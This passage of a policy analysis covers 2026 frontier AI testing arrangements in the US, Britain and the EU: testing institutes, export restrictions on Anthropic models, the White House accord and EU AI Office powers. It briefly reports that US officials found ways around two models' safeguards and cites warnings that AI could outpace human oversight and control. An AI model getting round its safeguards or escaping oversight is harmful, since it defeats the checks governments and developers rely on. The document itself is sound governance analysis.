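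Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. This overlooks CAISI, which had announced its 40 evaluations a month earlier. The order also never names CAISI, and it mentions the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, only among the officials to consult on the design. The White House would probably have put CAISI in charge if it had considered CAISI's skill the main source of its influence over developers. Instead, it gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and limited the benchmark to cyber capabilities. Help with biological weapons does not count towards the threshold, though an evaluator might consider it just as dangerous.

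The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish such criteria, and that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the developers, act as independent assessors. Their assessments would take extra time, although the centres already have secure facilities and specialist staff. The government has a fair reason to keep the threshold secret, since a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it, but this reason does not apply to the criteria for partners.

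The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that companies had no public starting date either. More than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August, and the government told them that it would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

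*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the framework's exemption for open-weight models. Early testing is especially valuable for these models because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a serious flaw after launch.

### How voluntary is it?

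Officially, no American developer needs permission to release a model. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That provision only prevents officials from using the section to create a licence, and another clause preserves every power the agencies already had under other laws.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released on 9 June. The export control directive barred foreign nationals from both models, even those who worked for Anthropic (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the government's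 reasoning but took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

So the government stopped two products within three days of their launch, with no licensing system and no vote in Congress. Other developers almost certainly noticed. At the end of June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with government officials approving access one by one, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that the result was a system of "soft compliance", in which a company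 has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

Others were less sure how the system worked. At the end of July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used to judge models. They also questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic and asked for clear public rules in place of changing instructions.

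Their complaint also matters abroad, because a foreign government that wants early access to an American model, or just wants its hospitals to keep using one, needs to know who in Washington can block this and on what grounds. In August 高 found that the White House had still not put any one official in charge, and that Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were leading the work together. The request in September that developers withhold new models from AISI came out of this informal system.

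### Skill or jurisdiction

Some of the evidence does favour skill. Companies give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, which they would be reluctant to do if they thought its staff careless or incompetent. OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and a company that merely tolerated the testers would have had little reason to do so. If officials really did find a way around Anthropic's safeguards, a technical finding led to the strongest action any government took against a frontier developer that summer. In the terms of Bach and Newman's theory of regulatory power, testing would then have helped the government discover the problem, and export law let it act.

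The US government's influence over developers grew in 2026 while CAISI, its main testing institute, was getting weaker. Between April and November, CAISI lost two directors and other staff, and stopped publishing. In the same months, the White House won a voluntary review window, stopped two models, limited the release of a third, and asked companies to keep new models from a close ally. If the government's influence came mainly from CAISI's skill, it should have shrunk over this period.

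There are other explanations for this. The models became more dangerous in the same period, which gave officials more reason to intervene and companies more reason to accept it. The NSA has its own cyber experts, so the government as a whole may not have lost much skill. Still, CAISI's expertise seems unlikely to have produced these results without the Commerce Department's legal powers.

The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic for reasons unrelated to test results. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals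 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The courts limit these powers, but slowly, and a company can lose a lot of business while it waits.

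A developer that remembers this dispute may treat a request from CAISI differently from the same request from AISI. The American record is therefore weak evidence that testing capacity produces leverage. It is better evidence that testing can help a state that already has leverage decide when to act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan of self-regulation.

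Under the accord, each company promises robust internal controls and works with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether those controls work. A committee of the company's board considers the internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and proposed a committee of about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

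Trump defended the accord by saying that the companies understood the need to police themselves and that AI was bringing enormous economic growth. He also expected rivals to watch one another, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This idea has some merit, since a developer is well placed to notice when a competitor cuts corners. But rivals also share an interest in avoiding strict rules, and a company that accuses another of carelessness may invite the same scrutiny.

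The accord has no penalties, which makes it less convincing, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Auditing also differs from evaluation, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls without establishing that the controls are good enough or that the model is incapable of something dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but said that day that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

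After the accord, Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, October 2026). He has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

### What Congress could do

Congress has several proposals to choose from. Members of both parties have put forward the FRONTIER Act in the House. The law firm Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan discussion draft from around the time of the June order, which would create a federal framework for AI governance and temporarily override certain state laws. This last point has divided the industry, because New York and California have passed frontier AI laws of their own. 高 set out the companies' positions in August:

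| Companies | Position and reasoning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wants one national safety standard to replace state laws, because a patchwork is hard to enforce and uses up resources that could go to safety research |
| Anthropic | Wants compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block high-risk models; wants state laws to stay unless Congress passes something at least as strong |
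| Google | Wants an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits, and updates to existing laws for harms such as those to children |
| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Oppose early limits on models themselves, because open models increase competition and help cyber defence |

Anthropic's draft bill was more cautious than its public position. On 16 October Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said that the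 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The advocates have a good point about the word "imminent". Testers usually find that a model could help someone do harm, but they rarely have evidence that anyone is about to. If a government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might have to wait until a test result was no longer much use. But Anthropic had just lost two products for 18 days under an order whose reasoning it disputed, so it understandably preferred to have a judge decide. Foreign customers might also feel safer if the White House had to persuade a court before cutting them off.

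The argument against any compulsory system, as given in the June order, is that heavy regulation would slow American innovation and weaken the country's lead. Compulsory tests could also delay useful releases, particularly if Congress imposed them without giving CAISI enough staff to do them on time. CAISI would struggle to examine every major model thoroughly on its present budget.

Lawmakers must also decide what kind of body CAISI should be. Its mandate currently comes from directives that the commerce secretary can rewrite without Congress. A law could give it a stable budget, a duty to publish, and a director whom the White House could not easily overrule. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues more generally for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who can write policy in the public interest. Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that the 2026 agreements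 were deliberately flexible so that testers could keep up with the technology, and that a statute written this year might not suit next year's models. Congress could meet much of this objection by writing CAISI's independence and duty to publish into law while leaving the choice of tests to its staff.

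## The 2026 American request to keep new models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request is evidence that AISI's access depends on American policy, because it was mainly this policy that had changed since the summer, and AISI's skill and British law had changed little.

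### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

Anthropic did not give AISI its model Mythos 5.1. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the company announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This wording suggests that the US government already had a say in who received the model.

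On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

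On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper said AISI again had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Politico had not named Google DeepMind in September. Either the request covered more companies than Politico knew, or the Telegraph was describing AISI's access in general.

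The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so AISI probably went without the model for longer.

### What is on the record

Much of this account depends on people whom the newspapers did not name.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI | Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the lack of access |
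| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait | Unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| OpenAI held a model back because of the request | No confirmation; OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph; no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Narayan's lobbying led to the reversal | The Telegraph |

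Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request is fairly well established, since officials of both governments described it and the British official had little reason to invent an embarrassing loss of access. The story about Narayan is weaker because it flatters the minister, and the people best placed to tell it had an interest in his success.

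Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop, whereas Politico reported a request. An order would have needed a legal basis, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June. A company can in principle refuse a request, but Anthropic had lost two products for 18 days that summer and had good reason not to refuse.

### The American reason

The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in American government networks, and someone could steal the model from any organisation that holds it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that even the AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

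The concern applies more to Mythos 5.1, which only some American organisations could use, than to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched before Politico published its report. Once a model is on general sale, withholding it from AISI does little to keep its abilities from foreigners. AISI mainly loses time and the special versions it needs for a thorough test.

The official also said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Narayan's evidence in July that AISI was already testing these companies' models before release. The two statements could both be true if American officials had always gone first but had previously finished early enough for AISI to test before launch. Otherwise, the official was presenting a new policy as an old one. The companies' nationality explains why Washington thought it was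 entitled to go first, but it is no reason to think that British testing is dangerous.

### The British reaction

Britain reacted mildly in public. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Anthropic's model. On 23 September, a day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible without threatening one.

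Once access was restored, only ministers changed their tone. On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which said AISI was not seeking to mandate requirements and named CAISI, under its new title, as a partner. Narayan was due to give a speech in London the same day arguing that the frontier companies must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves.

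AISI could hardly have made that speech, because it needs the companies' goodwill every few weeks. But the companies know that AISI and Narayan belong to the same government, so leaving such speeches to ministers protects AISI only as long as ministers do not turn their arguments into law.

### Does the episode show weakness or strength?

On a pessimistic reading, a state that tests models without jurisdiction over their developers has no leverage. AISI had spent nearly three years building its reputation, and a year earlier it had announced continuing work with both companies. Anthropic still held a model back at the White House's request, apparently without a formal order. The decision to restore access was also Washington's.

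This argument is convincing about access but goes too far about leverage in general. For years, while Washington had no objection, developers gave AISI models and fixed vulnerabilities it found. The episode shows that the American government can override British influence over a developer, but not that Britain never had any.

Supporters of AISI can read the reversal as proof that its testing was worth restoring. Britain had little leverage over the White House, so the Americans or the companies presumably saw some benefit in the tests. A foreign institute with mediocre staff might have waited much longer to resume testing, or never resumed it.

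But the reversal has several other possible explanations. The American official had described a delay until the United States had done its own tests, so officials may have finished them. Britain is also a close ally whose prime minister had just met Trump, and Washington might have done the same for such an ally even if its testers were unremarkable. American policy was also already changing. The White House had signed its accord with developers on 29 September, and on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters treated the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety work in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times.

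Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- **The order of testing.** If AISI now gets models at the same time as American testers, Britain won a real concession. If it gets them only after an American review, Washington has kept the rule and merely speeded it up.
- **The treatment of other allies.** Canada and Australia are also close intelligence partners of the United States, but their institutes are smaller. If they received models on the same terms as Britain, alliance would explain more than skill.
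- **What the two sides said in private.** Records might show that American officials or developers wanted particular AISI findings. They might equally show that Narayan offered something unrelated to testing.
- **The next alarming model.** Washington gave up little if it restored access after the danger had passed. If AISI kept its access to a model that really frightened the White House, that would be much stronger evidence of leverage.

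Until such evidence appears, the reversal suggests only that Washington finds AISI useful enough to tolerate, and Britain has not shown that it can insist on anything.

### Access since October

Access has probably held, though the public evidence is thin. In December, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had found two OpenAI tools able to beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. AISI is clearly still testing OpenAI's most capable products, but this finding does not show whether it had them before release. The article also cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools, which suggests that AISI still had that access.

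Anthropic's later models would be a better test, since Anthropic is the company known to have withheld a model. AISI could settle the matter by publishing the date it received each model next to the release date, without revealing anything about the results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on its privileged access. They suggest it should do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping British companies become trusted testers and helping set the requirements those companies must meet to evaluate models for critical infrastructure. This would make AISI less vulnerable to another American request, but it would also take staff away from the work that gives the institute early access to new models.

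### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety on 13 October, two days after the reported reversal. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

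*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Three of them bear directly on what happened in September. Britain has no statutory power to access a model, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

These gaps build on one another. A right of access would let testers see the model. Verification goes further: someone outside the company checks whether its safeguards and internal controls work as it says they do. A power to halt deployment would let the government act on a bad result. If Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in September and AISI had found something alarming, Britain would still have lacked verification and the power to halt deployment.

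The committee also asked who should hold such powers. It pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This suggests keeping the power to compel outside AISI, perhaps in a separate regulator that uses AISI's expertise.

Such a split makes it hard to decide what AISI should tell the regulator. Companies might become more guarded with AISI if it shared its findings, but without them the regulator would lack the best evidence in the country. Parliament could reduce the problem by requiring AISI to report only serious dangers, though companies and testers would argue about what counts as serious.

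The committee thought no single measure would be enough. Alongside targeted laws, it proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It recognised that most of the best models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both countries, to secure a convention in 2027.

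### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's principles

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Besides warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

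Burnham quoted the letter to MPs on 30 November and set out four principles for an international agreement. In the transcript that Byrne published, they are:

1. **Control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
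3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Countries should get as much benefit from AI as they can while keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

The third principle would change AISI's position most. Testers working inside a company could watch a model during development, so they would depend less on the company handing over a finished version in time. They would still need the company's permission to enter, which an American company could withdraw if Washington objected.

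AISI was clearly one influence on the Prime Minister, but not the only one. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and he told MPs that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. In reply, Burnham described his conversations with the companies but did not claim that any had agreed.

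Britain plans to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its help with independent evaluation to companies. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

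This uses AISI's strengths better than a confrontation over access would. Many governments lack the expertise to write technical standards for frontier models, so those that accept AISI's help may also adopt its ideas. But the G20 cannot enforce its declarations, and Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. If the United States refuses to sign, or signs only a version without the part on verification, the compact will have little effect on the companies that matter most.

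### Could a British law bind a developer that Washington tells to wait?

Two senior British officials disagreed publicly about testing AI models before release. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before releasing them. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that she compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose access to frontier models. Byrne counters that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

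The government's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill complicates Reynolds's position. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment from 19 October as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that what appears to be the same amendment would do far more. By her account, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever in the world it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it for refusing. The Bill had not become law by the end of November.

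Even a British law against selling any model that British testers haven't examined would do little to get them a model sooner after a request like the one in September. If a developer finished a model in March and the White House asked it to keep the model from foreigners until May, the developer could satisfy both governments by launching in Britain after May. The law would delay the British launch without giving the testers earlier access.

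Parliament would have found it even harder to force access to Mythos 5.1, because only American organisations could use it. With no British sales of the model to block, Parliament would have had to threaten the company's other products. A company facing that threat would weigh its possible losses in Britain against what Washington could do to it, which the June order had shown. Google DeepMind is more exposed to British courts because its headquarters are in London, but its American parent would face the same choice.

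A British law could make more difference when Washington has only made an informal request. A developer with a legal duty to admit British testers could tell the White House that it was unable to comply voluntarily. American officials would then have to back down or issue a formal order. They might well issue the order, but the company could challenge it in court, and it would turn a quiet disagreement into an open dispute with an ally. The law would also help when Washington did not care but the company was reluctant, as some developers reportedly were in 2024.

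Reynolds is right that such a law has a downside. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure fits Reynolds's argument that regulation puts companies off, although it could have other causes. But Britain had no frontier AI law when companies delayed or withheld those releases, or when AISI lost access in September. Avoiding legislation may keep developers cooperative, but it doesn't protect AISI's access when the developers' own government objects.

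Britain would need a promise from the White House that AISI can test new models alongside American testers. An agreement between the two countries' institutes would not be enough, because their 2024 agreement did not prevent the request.

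## The European Union: legal power to test, and the capacity to use it

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to demand access to a model and seek a fine if the developer refuses. The EU's market, one of the world's largest, gives the office further leverage. But the office has far fewer technical staff than Britain's AISI, which has skilled testers but no legal right to examine a model.

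### What the AI Act lets the AI Office do

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. All these developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, biological incidents or loss of control over the AI.

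The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, expected the package to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI but not the powers over general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to those powers. The AI Office now also supervises products whose makers developed the underlying model themselves, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

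The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else needed to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers. In practice, the AI Office usually talks to the company first. The Commission calls these informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

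Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, sets out what access the Commission can demand. Unlike AISI, which has to ask for such access, the Commission can order a developer to provide the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did.

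If a test finds problems, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore needs a competent test of the model before it can use that power, and cannot rely on suspicion and the size of the EU market.

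Withdrawal and recall do not have this condition, but the Commission must still find them "necessary and appropriate", a finding that would be hard to defend without good evidence about the model. In urgent cases, the procedural rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

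Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have intentionally or negligently broken the Act, failed to supply information, supplied misleading information, ignored a required measure or refused access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every violation.) The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

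The AI Office is not a licensing authority. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they go on the EU market. That duty falls on developers, who do not need the AI Office to approve the results before launch.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on systemic risk are broad, so in July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice that shows companies one way to meet them. Companies that follow its Safety and Security chapter write down how they will assess and limit systemic risks, and give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by about the time they release it. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

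The chapter calls for outside evaluators as well as internal tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than a similar one that has already passed assessment, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it means a shortage of testers weakens the rule. The company also chooses the evaluators, so they are less independent than experts the Commission appoints under Article 92.

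Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code does not change a company's legal duties, which Meta must still meet by other means, but it does change how the Commission treats the company. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

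### Who would do the testing

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. In an earlier answer to the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). AISI has over 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties.

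The AI Office has grown, but with difficulty. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, with only about 30 working on the Act, and called the office massively understaffed. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported more than 125 staff and a plan to hire another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. The office had 145 in July, so hiring probably fell short or people left. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement in the 2027 budget.

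The AI Office also buys expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, written when the tender was about to open, puts its main contract for technical help at €9.08 million. That is less than a sixth of AISI's budget for 2025/26 alone, although AISI's budget also pays for its staff and research. Five of the contract's six parts cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation; and wider social harms.

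A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the part on weapons. It will supply threat models, test questions and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, SecureBio, had already won a contract for similar tests from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). If the same specialists work for both the US and the EU, a government can hire outside specialists for part of its testing, and building a large institute of its own may matter less than it seems.

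Few outside experts can evaluate frontier models, and the EU's own rules on independence could reduce the number further. Before appointing an expert under Article 92, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer being evaluated, or with any other developer, over at least the past 12 months. The best private evaluators often work for the developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a company that wanted to delay an evaluation could use it to object to their appointment.

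Two scientific bodies contribute more advice than staff time. On 1 June, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and its members can carry out evaluations, but they work part-time at most and have other jobs. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has studied how to decide which models pose systemic risk, a question the Commission must keep revisiting as models improve. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

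The Commission seems to accept that this is not enough. Virkkunen announced in July that the EU would set up a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026 and a wider evaluation capacity by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The EU therefore gained its power to test at least several months before it expected to be able to use it fully.

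### Five months of negotiation over Mythos

Europe learned how little access it had when Anthropic introduced Mythos in the spring of 2026. AISI tested the model in April, but the EU had no comparable arrangement. On 6 May, members of the European Parliament complained that EU rules could not deal with the security risks of such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

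Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Before ENISA received anything, the US government's June export order cut off all foreigners' access to the successor model, Mythos 5. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the Commission's response that such controls "should not be discriminatory". When Washington began to relax the order at the end of June, certain American organisations regained access first, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026).

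ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that access followed five months of talks with Anthropic and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Britain's AISI had Mythos 5 before its release, with no law to help it, while the EU, a much larger market, waited until September. This is good evidence that skill and working relationships can get a tester access sooner than market size can. It is weaker evidence against legal power, because the EU had none that it could enforce until August. ENISA got access about five weeks after that power became enforceable. The new law may have helped, but so may the end of the American restrictions, and ENISA does not enforce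 the Act. AISI's lead was also fragile, since Anthropic kept its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, for American organisations alone.

### Models that nobody sells in Europe

Even with its new powers, the AI Office might have struggled to demand access to Mythos in the spring. The Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that shares a model only with a few American partners can therefore argue that the AI Office has no right to see it.

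The office can still learn that such models exist. According to the European Commission, a developer that realises it is building a model of the most advanced kind must report this to the Commission. A company that sells other products in Europe also has reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. But being told that a model exists is very different from testing it, and a company could spend years in court contesting a fine based on a disputed reading of the Act.

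This gap is a problem for safety because developers hold back the models that worry them most. The AI Office's access is therefore most certain for products that developers already consider safe enough to sell. A dangerous unreleased model can also cause harm in Europe if it escapes from a test or someone steals it.

### The first formal requests

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). One set of questions dealt with safety and another with copyright and transparency.

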